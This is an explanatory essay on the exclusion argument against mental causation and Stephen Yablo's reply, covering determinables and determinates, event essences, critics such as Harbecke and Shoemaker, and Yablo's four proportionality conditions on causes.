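# Yablo's proportionality principle and the causes of behaviour

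## What is the exclusion argument against mental causes?

Mental causation is the influence of mental states, such as pains, beliefs and decisions, on other events, especially on what people's bodies do. People take it for granted whenever they explain an action. But since the late 1960s, philosophers have discussed an argument that mental states have no such influence, because the physical causes of behaviour are enough to produce it on their own. Stephen Yablo, a philosopher at MIT, replied to this exclusion argument in his 1992 article "Mental Causation". Part of his reply was the general principle that a cause should be proportional to its effect, with neither too little detail nor too much.

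When someone stubs a toe and winces, we ordinarily say she winced because it hurt. A neurologist could instead explain that the injury sent signals up the leg, neurons in the brain fired in a certain pattern, and that pattern drove the muscles of the face. Let M be the pain, P the brain state and E the wince. If the neurologist's explanation is complete, P was enough to cause E, and it is hard to see what M added.

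### The pain and its realiser

Philosophers call P the pain's realiser, the particular physical state in which the pain consists on this occasion. Many hold two theses about mental states and their realisers that together raise a problem for mental causation.

One premise of the argument is supervenience, the thesis that there can be no mental difference without a physical difference. Harbecke (2013), in *Mental Causation and the New Compatibilism*, defines it more exactly as the claim that, necessarily, anything with a mental property also has some physical property that necessarily gives its bearer that mental property. So nobody could share all the physical properties of the woman with the stubbed toe and feel no pain.

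The other is multiple realisability, the possibility that one kind of mental state occurs through different kinds of physical state. Pain is the usual example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* (2003) points out that two people in pain probably differ slightly in their neurology, that cats and dogs differ from people, and that an octopus may differ enormously.

Given both theses, P guarantees the pain, but the pain does not guarantee P, since it could have had another realiser. Being in pain and having this firing pattern are therefore different properties, because if they were the same, each would guarantee the other. Bacchini (2011), in *Mental Causation*, quotes Yablo's 1992 statement that a physical property detailed enough to guarantee a mental property is always too detailed for the mental property to guarantee it in return.

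One could accept this and still insist that the particular pain she felt this morning was just a particular brain event. That helps less than it seems to, because a cause has its effects through only some of its properties. In an example of Fred Dretske's, a soprano's high note shatters a glass because of its acoustic properties, not because of any meaning it may have. Likewise, the brain event may have produced the wince through its electrical and chemical properties, and its being painful may have been irrelevant. Jaegwon Kim, who did most to develop the exclusion argument, also held that different properties make for different events. On that account, it hardly matters whether the argument is about properties or events.

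### Yablo's three premises

Yablo's 1992 version, as Bacchini restates it for properties, goes like this:

1. Exclusion: when one property is causally sufficient for an event, no property distinct from it has any causal relevance to that event.
2. Physical determinism: for every physical event, there is a physical property causally sufficient for it.
3. Dualism: every mental property is distinct from every physical property.

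A state is causally sufficient for an effect if, given the circumstances and the laws, its occurrence guarantees the effect. Causal relevance is weaker and requires only that the state contribute something to the effect. The three premises together imply epiphenomenalism, the view that mental states have physical causes but no physical effects.

By premise 2, some physical property P was sufficient for the wince. By premise 3, the pain is distinct from P. So far, the pain and P may both have contributed to the wince. The argument needs premise 1 to conclude that the pain contributed nothing.

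Premise 2 is a strong form of the causal closure of the physical, also called completeness: every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. The usual support for closure is that physicists and physiologists have filled many gaps in their causal accounts without ever needing an irreducibly mental force. This support is inductive, and the thesis does not look like a conceptual truth. The argument does not depend on strict determinism, because one can weaken closure to allow physical causes that only fix the chances of their effects. Closure alone is also compatible with mental causes, as long as their physical effects have physical causes too.

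### Why exclusion is tempting

In *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations*, Yablo uses a scene from Ray Bradbury's novel *Dandelion Wine* to show the appeal of premise 1. Early one morning, twelve-year-old Douglas Spaulding climbs to his grandparents' cupola and starts giving orders. He points, and windows light up across the countryside. He calls for his family to wake, and alarm clocks ring. The courthouse clock booms. He points east, and the sun begins to rise. Douglas believes all this happens because he commands it.

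Anyone who read the scene as a report of real events would think him deluded, because the turning cogwheel and the swinging clapper already guaranteed the clock's boom, and his shouting contributed nothing. This reasoning uses the exclusion principle.

Yablo then applies the principle to something Douglas does seem to control, the movement of his own finger. The physical antecedents of that movement guaranteed it, just as the clockwork guaranteed the boom, and his decision to point is distinct from those antecedents. By the same reasoning, the decision contributed nothing to the movement, and Douglas is as deluded about his finger as he is about the sun.

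The story explains very well why people accept the principle, but it is weaker evidence that the principle holds without exception. Douglas's shout and the clockwork are separate processes, and the clock would boom even without the shout. A decision and its realiser are not separate in this way because, given supervenience, nobody could remove the decision and leave everything physical in place. The principle might therefore be right about shouts and clocks but wrong about a state and its own realiser.

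### Kim's version

Kim wrote in 1989 that a full and sufficient cause "appears to exclude other independent purported causes" (quoted in Beakley, *Kim on Causal Exclusion*). Yablo's premise uses "distinct" where Kim uses "independent". The pain is distinct from P but not obviously independent of it, and if it is not independent, Kim's wording does not by itself rule out the pain as a cause.

Yablo's wording has the opposite fault of ruling out too much. Suppose two members of a firing squad hit the victim at once, and either bullet would have killed. Each shot was sufficient, so by premise 1 each makes the other irrelevant, and neither shot killed the victim. Similarly, if the world is deterministic, yesterday's state of the world was already sufficient for today's wince, so today's brain state is as irrelevant as the pain. The usual repairs are to compare only simultaneous causes and to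 make an exception for overdetermination, the production of one effect by two or more causes, each sufficient for it. *Mental Causation, Autonomy and Action Theory* cites a wording of Kim's closure principle that already specifies the time, on which a physical event with a cause at t has a sufficient physical cause at t.

With the repairs made, Kim's argument begins by supposing that the pain caused the wince. By closure, the wince also had a sufficient physical cause at the time of the pain, namely P, and the pain is not P. By exclusion, either the wince was overdetermined, as the death before the firing squad was, or one of the two was not a cause of it. Kim thought it "absurd" to suppose that people's behaviour is overdetermined every time they act. Closure requires a sufficient physical cause, so P cannot be the one rejected. Kim therefore concludes that the pain did not cause the wince.

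Kim extended the reasoning to mental effects. If the pain makes the woman resolve to wear shoes indoors, the resolution has a realiser too. On Kim's view, the pain could cause the resolution only by causing that realiser. The realiser is a physical event, so the argument applies again.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the exclusion argument, if it works, threatens every property with many possible physical realisers, including many in biology and geology. Some philosophers, including Jerry Fodor, find this reassuring because nobody seriously doubts that such properties have effects, so something must be wrong with the argument. That seems a fair reason to reject the conclusion, but it does not identify the faulty premise.

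### The ways out

Kroedel, in *The Exclusion Problem*, sets out the dispute as five claims, each plausible, that are inconsistent or close to it:

- Distinctness: no mental event is a physical event.
- Efficacy: some mental events have physical effects.
- Completeness: a physical event that has any cause has a physical one.
- Exclusion: overdetermination aside, an effect has only one cause at a given time.
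- Non-overdetermination: mental events do not systematically overdetermine their effects.

Every response to the argument gives something up, and some philosophers give up distinctness by identifying the mind with the brain. The obstacle is multiple realisability, which Kim and David Lewis answered by treating pain-in-humans as one physical property and pain-in-octopuses as another. As a result, a human and an octopus in pain no longer share a single property of being in pain. Yablo objects that identity "runs away from" the problem of how mental states could affect the body if they are different from physical states.

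Giving up efficacy means accepting epiphenomenalism. T. H. Huxley accepted it in 1874, writing that the feeling of volition is only "the symbol of that state of the brain" which causes the act. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation*, this view implies that bodies without minds would behave exactly as ours do. It also makes it hard to see why anyone should be held responsible for what their body does.

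A few philosophers reject completeness. Lynne Rudder Baker argued that if the principle conflicts with our explanatory practices, so many of which cite mental states, we should reject it. Others look for causal gaps in chemistry or physics. Harbecke mentions Robert Bishop and Harald Atmanspacher's objection that the fundamental laws of physics have no direction of time, and so contain nothing that corresponds to cause and effect. Yablo does not dispute completeness.

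Accepting overdetermination is more defensible than the firing squad example suggests. Andrew Melnyk called it an "intolerable coincidence" that two independent processes should converge on the same movement whenever anyone acts. This objection has force against a soul that works alongside the brain, but it is much weaker against a pain that the brain state guarantees, because the two could hardly fail to occur together.

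Yablo takes the remaining option, which is to reject or restrict exclusion. Weslake (2024), in *Exclusion Excluded*, calls this position compatibilism and counts Yablo among its adherents. Yablo holds that the pain is related to its realiser as red is to scarlet, which is a more specific way of being red. Red is a determinable and scarlet is one of its determinates, and Yablo wrote in 1992 that exclusion "does not apply to determinates and their determinables". He therefore keeps premises 2 and 3 and restricts premise 1. Douglas's shout is still irrelevant to the clock, but his decision is again a possible cause of his finger's movement.

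Once exclusion no longer rules out the pain, the pain and the brain state are both candidates for the cause of the wince, and someone could still prefer the brain state. Yablo argues for the pain by appealing to proportionality, which he defines with counterfactuals.

### Counterfactuals and nearest worlds

A counterfactual is a conditional about what would have happened if things had gone differently, such as "if she had not stubbed her toe, she would not have winced". It is usually written A □→ B, for "if A had been the case, B would have been the case", with ¬ for "not" and & for "and".

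The standard way to evaluate such conditionals, due to Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. Roughly, A □→ B is true when B holds in all the nearest A-worlds, meaning the worlds where A is true that are most similar overall to the actual one. For the conditional about the toe, these are worlds whose history matches ours until just before the accident, when her foot lands slightly to the left and events then unfold by the usual laws. She does not wince in those worlds. In other worlds, her foot misses the furniture but a wasp stings her at the same instant. These do not count because they depart further from what happened. If A is impossible, there are no A-worlds, so A □→ B is vacuously true.

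The weaker "might" conditional, A ◇→ B, is true when B holds in at least one of the nearest A-worlds, so A □→ B is false if A ◇→ ¬B is true.

An effect depends counterfactually on a cause if the effect would not have occurred had the cause not occurred (¬C □→ ¬E). The clock does not depend on Douglas's shout in this sense, but his finger does seem to depend on his decision. Kroedel treats such dependence as sufficient for causation. Kim was not satisfied with it, since the wince may depend on the pain only because the pain depends on P. In that case, P would cause the wince and the pain would contribute nothing.

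The notation also gives a test for overdetermination. Two events C and D overdetermine E only if each would have managed without the other:

(C & ¬D) □→ E

(D & ¬C) □→ E

The case of the two shots fits the exclusion principle, but a court with two jurors whose verdict must be unanimous is a counterexample. Both jurors vote to convict, and the defendant goes to jail. Each vote is a cause, and neither would have sufficed without the other, so the outcome has two simultaneous causes but is not overdetermined. The exclusion principle is therefore false as a claim about all causes. Kroedel adds that its defenders can restrict it to pairs of a mental and a physical cause, which brings back the problem for mental causes.

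With P as the brain state, M as the pain and E as the woman's wince, the two conditionals are (P & ¬M) □→ E and (M & ¬P) □→ E. If supervenience holds, P cannot occur without M, so the first conditional is vacuously true. A dualist who thinks only laws of nature connect mind and brain can allow that P could occur without M. In the nearest world where it does, one of those laws fails but the physics is unchanged, so the woman still winces.

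People disagree about the conditional concerning M without P. Kroedel discusses someone whose headache, realised by firing c-fibres, makes his hand move towards an aspirin. If the headache had been realised differently, perhaps by x-fibres, which humans do not actually have, the easiest way of installing them might not have kept the outgoing connections intact, and the hand might not have moved. If so, the headache and its realiser do not overdetermine the movement, and even the restricted exclusion principle fails.

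Yablo and Kroedel both want to rescue mental causes from exclusion, but they rely on opposite answers about the same kind of conditional. Yablo favours the pain over the brain state to the extent that the wince would still have occurred with a different neural implementation, that is, to the extent that (M & ¬P) □→ E is true. Whether it is true depends largely on how finely one describes P. If P is c-fibre firing in general, the nearest alternative may involve rebuilding part of the nervous system, and Kroedel's doubt about the conditional is reasonable. If P is the exact pattern in which her neurons fired that morning, the nearest alternative differs by a few cells, with all the wiring in place, and she very probably still winces.

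## Why does causal sufficiency not single out the cause?

Closure implies that the woman's wince had a sufficient physical cause. In the exclusion argument, this cause is P, the pattern in which her neurons fired. P could produce the wince only if nerves connected her brain to her face and the muscles worked. The definition of causal sufficiency includes the words "given the circumstances" to allow for such conditions.

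The pain can be sufficient for the wince in the same sense. By supervenience, anyone in pain has some physical property that necessitates pain. Suppose we could list all such properties as P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on, with P somewhere on the list. Anyone in pain has at least one of the listed properties, and anyone who has one of them is in pain. Necessarily, then,

M ↔ (P₁ ∨ P₂ ∨ P₃ ∨ …)

where ↔ means "if and only if" and ∨ means "or". *Mental Causation by Counterfactual Dependence* draws this equivalence from the definition of supervenience. Now add the assumption that each realiser on the list would have made her wince in the circumstances. Whichever one she had, she would have winced. Her being in pain therefore guaranteed the wince, just as P did.

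The pain was sufficient for the wince only if every realiser of it would have made her wince, and that assumption could be false. An octopus's pain state, put into a human skull, might have no connection to the face, in which case she could have been in pain without wincing. Whether the pain was sufficient therefore depends on what counts as part of the circumstances. If they include a human nervous system with its usual connections, the octopus realiser is excluded because it could not occur in those circumstances. The remaining realisers are patterns of human neural activity that differ in detail, and plausibly all of them would make her wince.

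There has to be a limit on what counts as one of the circumstances. If P counted, the pain would be sufficient for the wince, but so would the colour of the wallpaper. Replacing "guarantees" with a counterfactual would not help either. The actual world is nearer to itself than any other world is, so "if the wallpaper had been blue, she would have winced" is true whenever the wallpaper was in fact blue and she winced.

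Suppose that her pain (M) and her brain state (P) are both sufficient for the wince. Yablo's exclusion premise then applies in both directions. P is sufficient and M is distinct from it, so M is irrelevant. But M is also sufficient and distinct from P, so P is irrelevant too, and nothing in her head at that moment caused the wince. People who use the premise to deny that the pain caused the wince apply it in only one direction, usually because they regard the brain state as more basic.

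Yablo concedes that if neural states were prior to mental ones, mental states would be left out of the causal story, as Huxley said. But in *The Seven Habits of Highly Effective Thinkers*, he calls the idea of a lower and prior level "only a metaphor" and advises readers not to let mental states depend on their physical counterparts. Many philosophers would reply that supervenience is such a dependence. If they are right, P's priority counts against the pain as a cause, but P's sufficiency alone still does not.

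### Idle detail

Adding irrelevant facts to a sufficient condition also leaves it sufficient. If P guarantees the wince in the circumstances, then so does P together with any other fact compatible with it. Let X be the fact that she was wearing green socks. P holds in any situation where P & X holds, so P & X guarantees the wince as well. Nobody would say that the cause of her wince included the colour of her socks, yet P & X is as sufficient for the wince as P is.

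Removing enough detail from P, however, leaves something that no longer guarantees a wince, such as the fact that some of her neurons were active. Sufficiency therefore sets a minimum for how much detail a cause must include, but no maximum.

The socks are easy to dismiss because they have nothing to do with her brain, but detail that belongs to the brain state itself is harder to dismiss. Let P⁺ be the same firing pattern together with the exact position of every sodium ion in the neurons involved. P⁺ is sufficient for the wince, and it is distinct from P because the neurons could have fired in the same pattern with the ions placed slightly differently. By the exclusion principle, P is therefore irrelevant. One can repeat this step with more detailed states until there is no detail left to add. So the principle rules out the firing pattern in the neurologist's explanation for the same reason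 that it rules out the pain.

### Sophie the pigeon

Yablo's argument against exclusion in "Mental Causation" turns on a simple case of this kind. Trainers have conditioned a pigeon called Sophie to peck at red triangles. One day they show her a triangle that is a particular shade of red, scarlet, and she pecks. The exclusion principle gives the following result:

1. The triangle's being scarlet was sufficient, in the circumstances, for Sophie to peck.
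2. Being red is distinct from being scarlet, since a crimson triangle is red and not scarlet.
3. So the triangle's being red was irrelevant to her pecking.

The conclusion is absurd, because she had learned to peck at red. The two premises are hard to deny, so Yablo rejects the principle that leads from them to the conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Determinables and Determinates* quotes him calling it a truism that "determinates do not contend with their determinables for causal influence".

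One counterexample is enough to refute the exclusion principle as a claim about all distinct properties, but it does not show that the principle fails for the pain. A defender of exclusion can restate the principle so that it no longer applies to red and scarlet but might still apply to pains and brain states. Yablo therefore needs the further claim that the pain is related to P as red is to scarlet, or at least in a similar enough way.

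Some philosophers accept the third step and deny that it is absurd. As Harbecke reports, Carl Gillett, Bradley Rives and Sven Walter hold that Sophie's case is about explanation. On their view, "because it was red" and "because it was scarlet" can both be good explanations of the peck, but scarlet caused it and red contributed nothing further. Walter argues for this in *Determinables, Determinates, and Causal Relevance* (2007) on the ground that a determinate already gives its bearer every causal power that the effect requires.

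This position is consistent, but anyone who dismisses red on these grounds must also dismiss scarlet, because the triangle had an exact shade that was sufficient for the peck and distinct from being scarlet. They must then dismiss the shade too, because beneath it the surface had an exact chemical composition. In the end only fully specific properties would have effects, and almost nothing that people mention in everyday life or in neurology is that specific. The conviction that it mattered to Sophie that the triangle was red seems to me at least as secure as any general principle that leads to this conclusion.

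Yablo later varied the training in *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations*. One pigeon learns to peck at patches that are both red and round, and another at crimson patches of any shape. Redness is not sufficient to make either bird peck. The second, for example, would ignore a scarlet patch. Yet Yablo thinks nobody would say of either bird that the patch's redness made no difference. So a property does not compete with a more specific version of itself, whether the bird has learned to respond to the property or to the more specific version.

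A further question is whether red and scarlet both caused Sophie's peck. Wilson (2009), in *Determination, realization and mental causation*, observes that if a cause has to make a difference, being scarlet does not seem to qualify, although she thinks both properties can be relevant by belonging to different systems of laws. Yablo uses Sophie again to explain proportionality, which favours red. His argument against exclusion requires only the weaker claim that scarlet does not deprive red of its influence.

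### Determination between properties

The Cambridge logician W. E. Johnson introduced the terms "determinable" and "determinate" in 1921. They are relative: red is a determinable of scarlet but itself a determinate of colour. Yablo's account of the relation, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, begins with a comparison to identity. P is identical to Q if being P is the same thing as being Q. P determines Q if to be P is to be Q "not simpliciter, but in a specific way". He then gives a condition that every case must meet. P determines Q only if:

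- necessarily, whatever has P has Q; and
- possibly, something has Q without having P.

Scarlet and red satisfy both parts, and so do the brain state and the pain, given supervenience for the first part and multiple realisability for the second. *Determining the Mental-to-Physical Relationship* (2025) counts this fit as one of the proposal's main attractions for physicalists.

This fit shows less than it seems to, though, because the condition is, as Yablo admits, only necessary for one property to be a determinate of another. Being red and round meets the condition, since anything red and round must be red, and a thing can be red without being round. But being red and round is not a determinate of red, because it adds a shape, which is independent of colour, whereas scarlet is a way of being red. The two parts of the condition therefore do not settle whether the brain state is a way of being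 in pain or a combination of pain with something else.

John Searle had offered a stricter criterion in 1959, which required a conceptual connection between the terms. Anyone who understands "scarlet" can work out that scarlet things are red, but nobody can work out from a description of a firing pattern that it is painful, so the criterion would exclude brain states. Yablo drops the requirement. Harbecke reports Yablo's example of a liquid at 95°C. Everything with a certain fully detailed microphysical property K has that temperature, but other things have that temperature without having K. On Yablo's view, having K is a specific way of being at 95°C, although conceptual analysis would not reveal this. Identity does not require a conceptual connection either, since water could be H₂O without the word "water" implying anything about hydrogen. I think Yablo is right, because what a property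 can cause should not depend on what people can work out about it from their concepts.

### Determination between events

The pain that made the woman wince was a particular event. Yablo extends determination to events in two 1992 articles, "Mental Causation" and "Cause and Essence". An event p determines an event q if for p to occur is for q to occur in a certain way.

Suppose a bolt in a bridge snaps suddenly. Yablo distinguishes the bolt's snapping from its sudden snapping, though they happen in the same place at the same time. The snapping could still have occurred if the bolt had given way over several minutes, but the sudden snapping could not, so they can have different effects. If a slower break would have given a repair crew time to prop up the beam, it seems more accurate to say that the beam fell because of the sudden snapping than because of the snapping.

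The difference between the two is a difference in their essences. An event's essence is, roughly, the set of properties without which it could not have occurred. Suppose that both events have these four properties:

- F: being a snapping of this bolt
- G: occurring at a certain place and time
- H: being sudden
- I: being loud

The essence of the snapping is {F, G} and the essence of the sudden snapping is {F, G, H}. Loudness is in neither set, so either event could have occurred quietly. Because the snapping has fewer essential properties, it occurs in more possible worlds, including some where the bolt gives way slowly. One event determines another when its essence includes all of the other's and something more.

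Yablo has to restrict what can go into an essence. If the snapping's essence included being identical to the snapping, no other event could have that property, so the essence of the sudden snapping could never contain the essence of the snapping. He therefore allows only categorical properties, which concern how an event is in a given world and not how it could or would have been. Harbecke finds this first definition circular and sets out Yablo's more exact condition, on which a property is categorical only if, whenever one event's essence contains another's, either both events have the property or neither does. Being sudden meets this condition, because the snapping and the sudden snapping were both sudden. Being able to have happened slowly does not, because only the snapping could have happened slowly. The definition still explains "categorical" in terms of essences and essences in terms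 of categorical properties, so one has to understand the two notions together.

In the case of the woman's toe, the proposal is that her pain and her brain event occurred together, and that the essence of the brain event contains the essence of the pain. The brain event could not have occurred without the pain, but the pain could have occurred with some of her neurons firing differently, so they are two events. They are not separate from each other, though, as Douglas's shout and the clockwork are. If the brain event excluded the pain as a cause, it would be excluding something contained in itself.

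Kim had said something similar about Sebastian's stroll and Sebastian's leisurely stroll. In a passage of his 1993 book that Harbecke quotes, he called them "different, if not entirely distinct, events" because the leisurely stroll includes the stroll. If the pain is related to the brain event as the stroll is to the leisurely stroll, then the pain and the brain event are not entirely distinct either, and a principle about distinct causes does not apply to them. Kim would not have accepted that they are related in this way.

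A more basic objection is that there was only one snapping, which people can describe with or without the word "suddenly", and likewise only one event in the woman's head. That would remove the competition between events but bring back the problem of Dretske's soprano. Yablo's coincident events have the advantage that the difference between being a pain and having P is a difference between the events themselves.

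### Parts without size

In later work, Yablo describes pain as part of the brain state, and he distinguishes two kinds of part. The Battle of the Bulge is an extensive part of the Second World War because it covers only some of the war's places and times. Socrates' drinking the hemlock is an intensive part of his guzzling it. The drinking and the guzzling cover the same stretch of time, but the guzzling occurs only in those possible worlds where he drank it in a certain way. Yablo says that a whole exceeds its extensive parts in size and its intensive parts in strength.

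On this picture, the pain is part of the brain state, because whenever the brain state occurs, the pain occurs and further conditions hold as well. Yablo's slogan is that "wholes don't preempt their parts". For example, a crowd that blocks a road does not make the people in its front row irrelevant.

The change of vocabulary also makes the proposal less demanding. Yablo's two main examples of intensive parts are a determinable, which is part of its determinate, and a conjunct, which is part of a conjunction. The patch's being red, for example, is part of its being red and round. Either relation between the pain and P is enough to resist exclusion, so the argument does not require determination in the strict sense.

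### Is a pain to its realiser as red is to scarlet?

Much of the criticism concerns determination in the strict sense. Critics typically pick a feature of the relation between colours and their shades and argue that realisation lacks it.

Determinates at the same level exclude one another, so nothing can be scarlet all over and crimson all over at the same time. Realisers of pain do not obviously behave like this. If surgeons gave someone x-fibres in addition to her c-fibres, both might fire at once, and she would have two realisers of the same kind of pain. *Crimson brain, red mind* (2008) makes this objection and adds a second requirement, that no property can be a determinate of more than one determinable. This still allows scarlet to come under both red and colour, because red is itself a determinate of colour. But a brain state could easily realise two unrelated mental properties, such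 as a pain and a worry about being late.

Describing realisers more finely can answer the first objection, but it makes the second worse. If the realiser of the pain is the total state of the woman's brain, it does exclude the alternatives, because nobody can be in two complete brain states at once. But her total brain state also realises everything else she was thinking and feeling at that moment. A narrower description reduces this second problem but makes the first worse, and it is hard to find a description that clearly avoids both.

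*Crimson brain, red mind* gives as its third requirement that a determinable and its determinates belong to one series, in which each property has a wider scope than the one before, as with scarlet, red and coloured. The paper denies that brain states and mental states form such a series. It anticipates that Yablo could loosen his notion of determination to remove all three requirements, but argues that the result would be too general to compete with existing theories of how the mental and the physical are related.

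Another objection is that realisers of pain do not seem to differ in the way determinates do. Scarlet and crimson differ as colours. Johnson noted that colours vary in hue, brightness and saturation, and Eric Funkhouser built his 2006 account of determination on such dimensions. Two realisers of pain, however, may differ in which cells fire or what those cells consist of, and these do not look like differences in pain. The woman's pain may have been as specific as a pain can be just by having an exact intensity, quality and location. If so, the neural details do not make it a more specific pain in the way that being scarlet makes a triangle more specifically red.

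Douglas Ehring and Walter also deny that realisation is determination. In *Determination and mental causation*, Sara Worley develops an account of determination that she considers more adequate than Yablo's. She argues that mental and physical properties do not meet its requirements on either of two common views of the mind: that each mental event is a physical event, or that mental properties are dispositions.

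Wilson defends Yablo against Ehring, Funkhouser and Walter. She holds that the feature that matters for mental causation is that a determinate is a more specific way of having its determinable, and that a relation can have this feature while lacking some other features of the determinate-determinable relation. She answers the objection about dimensions with an example from colour science. Metamers are colours that look identical but consist of different mixtures of wavelengths. Someone who judges colours only by appearance will think that a given shade is fully specific, but a scientist who studies metamers can specify it further by its wavelengths. Wilson sees no reason to deny that metamers are determinates of ordinary colours. Likewise, a pain might be fully specific in how it feels and still be further specifiable in neural terms.

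The example shows that a property can be complete along every dimension that one inquiry uses and incomplete for another. It is less clear that the example applies to pain. We expect to find light of certain wavelengths when we look further into colour, so it seems natural to count wavelength as a respect in which colours vary. Wilson and her opponents disagree roughly about whether neural activity is likewise a respect in which pains vary.

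The objections make it doubtful that brain states are determinates of mental states in Johnson's sense. They are much weaker evidence that brain states and mental states compete as causes. Whether two shades can cover the same triangle has no evident bearing on whether the triangle's being scarlet makes its being red irrelevant. A critic would have to show that determinables avoid competing with their determinates because of the feature that pains lack.

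### Harbecke's defence of Yablo

Harbecke goes further and argues that this dispute misses Yablo's theory. Critics usually attribute to Yablo a short argument about properties: determinables and determinates do not compete, mental properties are determinables of physical ones, and so mental properties do not compete with physical ones. According to Harbecke, the theory is really about events and rests on their essences. The example of red and scarlet is only a guide. It shows that two things can be related in a way that lets them differ without competing, which gives a reason to look for such a relation between events. Yablo finds it in the containment of essences. On this reading, Yablo can agree that pains are not determinables in the classical sense, since he asked only whether mental phenomena might be determinables "in something like the traditional sense".

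This is a fair account of how the 1992 article develops, and it answers the objection that realisers might not exclude one another. The definition of determination between events allows one event's essence to contain the essences of two others, so a brain event that is both a pain and a worry is not a problem either.

But the defence leaves Yablo needing another argument, because supervenience is only a claim about which properties people have. His theory requires that whenever a pain occurs, a physical event occurs whose essence contains the essence of the pain. Yablo tries to derive this from supervenience by arguing that each of the pain's mental properties has a necessitating physical property, and that these physical properties could hardly belong to anything except a physical event that underlies the pain. Harbecke points out that a critic can then ask why the mental properties supervene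 on the physical ones, and he finds no answer in Yablo.

Harbecke also has an objection of his own, which takes the form of a trilemma. The essence of the pain contains certain properties, and they must be mental, physical or neither:

- If they are mental, the essence of the brain event contains mental properties too, and it becomes unclear why the brain event counts as physical. By completeness, moreover, the rest of its essence should already be enough for the wince, so the mental properties seem to do nothing.
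- If they are physical, the pain is only a less detailed physical event, and it is unclear what makes it mental.
- If they are neutral, "mental" and "physical" are just labels, and no distinctively mental cause remains.

Of these, the mental option seems closest to what Yablo needs, because a pain that could have occurred without hurting would hardly be a pain. The worry about calling the brain event physical is then not very serious, since, given supervenience, any event that has P essentially must be painful. The worry about redundancy is more serious, because it repeats the exclusion argument with properties inside an essence in place of events. To answer it, Yablo would have to say that being painful does not compete with the physical properties that necessitate it. This is the claim about properties that Harbecke says the theory can do without, so the argument from Sophie is probably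 more than a guide.

Harbecke's own suggestion for escaping the trilemma draws on Daniel Dennett's idea of a real pattern. An arrangement contains a pattern if it can be described more briefly than by listing every element and its position. For example, small hearts and rings may be arranged to form large question marks, and "question marks of such a size" is a much shorter description than a list of the hearts and rings. The pattern exists whether or not anyone has described it.

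In *Mental Causation and the Determination Relation*, Peter Menzies maintains that neither the case of red and scarlet nor its similarity to the mental case has the force Yablo thought it had. He thinks they point to a better answer based on contrastive causation, on which a cause explains why one thing happened rather than another.

### Shoemaker's subset of powers

Sydney Shoemaker reached a similar position from a different starting point. He held that a property is the property it is because of the causal powers it gives to things that have it. Schroer, in *Can determinable properties earn their keep?*, explains how this applies to determinables. Scarlet things can do everything that red things can do simply by being red, such as making Sophie peck, and they can also do things that depend on the particular shade. The powers of red are therefore a proper subset of the powers of scarlet.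 Shoemaker makes the same claim about mental properties and their realisers. Pain and P both have the power to make people wince, but P has many further powers, such as the power to produce a particular trace on a brain scan.

This makes precise the idea that the pain is part of its realiser, and it does not require realisers of pain to exclude one another or to differ as pains. Shoemaker at first held that all realisation is determination. By 2007 he treated determination as only one kind of realisation but kept the claim about subsets, which suggests that he did not think the classical relation was essential either.

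An obvious objection to this view is that if P has every power that the pain has, P can produce the wince, and the pain appears to be a second cause where one would do. Gillett and Rives appeal to Occam's razor. They argue that we should believe in only as many properties as we need to account for what things can do, and that the determinates already account for all of it. Shoemaker acknowledged in 2007 that his view might seem to imply objectionable overdetermination.

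Schroer replies that the complaint assumes that a property is a cause of an effect whenever it includes the power to produce that effect and the conditions are right. Shoemaker can deny this. He says that when Sophie pecked at the scarlet triangle, the instance of red "did the causing", because scarlet includes many powers that had nothing to do with the peck. Both properties included the power to produce the peck, so Shoemaker needs a further condition to choose between them. He adopts Yablo's condition that the cause must be proportional to the effect.

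## What makes a cause proportional to its effect?

Under Yablo's principle, a cause should have the features its effect needed and no others. Yablo applies to causes an idea that David Hume used as a rule for inference. Hume wrote in 1748 that anyone who infers a cause from its effect must "proportion the one to the other". If one pan of a balance rises with ten ounces on it, we can conclude that the other pan holds more than ten ounces, but we have no reason to think it holds more than a hundred. Hume used this rule against people who reason from the state of the world to a creator far better than the world itself.

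John Stuart Mill came closer to this in *A System of Logic* (1843). He took the cause, strictly speaking, to be the whole set of conditions from which the effect invariably follows, excluding any circumstance that can be absent while the effect still occurs. So the cause includes everything the effect needs and leaves out the rest, such as the colour of the woman's socks.

The example of the bolt in the bridge goes back to Donald Davidson's 1967 article "Causal Relations". According to the survey *Proportionality in Causation, Part I*, Davidson thought that "the bolt snapped" and "the bolt snapped suddenly" describe the same event. If the bridge fell only because the break was sudden, both descriptions name the cause, but only the second explains the collapse. Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit made a related distinction in 1988. In their example, Fred coughs during a concert and annoys the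 conductor, who would have been just as annoyed by anyone else's cough. They held that Fred's cough caused the annoyance, but that the more general fact that someone coughed explains it.

Hilary Putnam argued for the value of generality in 1975. A square peg slightly less than an inch wide passes through a hole an inch square, but not through a round hole an inch across. In principle, one could calculate the path of every particle in the peg and deduce that the peg never gets through the round hole. Putnam thought this a terrible explanation, if it was one at all, because the only facts that matter are that the peg and the board are rigid and the peg is too wide from corner to corner. The same peg made of any other rigid material would have stuck too.

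Davidson and Putnam were writing about explanation. Yablo could make the same point about causation because he counts the snapping and the sudden snapping as two events.

### The four conditions of 1992

In "Mental Causation", Yablo set four conditions on a candidate cause C of an effect E. Let C⁻ be any more general version of C, and C⁺ any more specific version. For example, if C is the sudden snapping, the snapping is a C⁻.

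- Contingent: if C had not occurred, E would not have occurred. In symbols, ¬C □→ ¬E.
- Adequate: if C had not occurred, then if it had, E would have occurred. In symbols, ¬C □→ (C □→ E).
- Required: for every C⁻, if C⁻ had occurred without C, E would not have occurred. In symbols, (C⁻ & ¬C) □→ ¬E.
- Enough: no C⁺ is required for E.

Contingency is ordinary counterfactual dependence. Adequacy nests one counterfactual inside another because the simpler C □→ E is trivially true of any C that occurred along with E, as it was of the blue wallpaper. The nested version avoids this by going first to the nearest worlds without C, and then from those to the nearest worlds with C.

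Suppose a woman tosses a coin, chance alone decides how it lands, and it lands heads. "If she had tossed it, it would have landed heads" is true, because both things happened. But in a world where she leaves the coin in her pocket, it might have landed tails if she had tossed it. Her toss was therefore not adequate for heads.

The last two conditions concern detail. Yablo explains "required" as "nothing less would have done" and "enough" as "nothing more was needed". A cause with too much detail is not required, because a less detailed version would have had the same effect. A cause with too little detail is not enough, because some more specific version of it is required.

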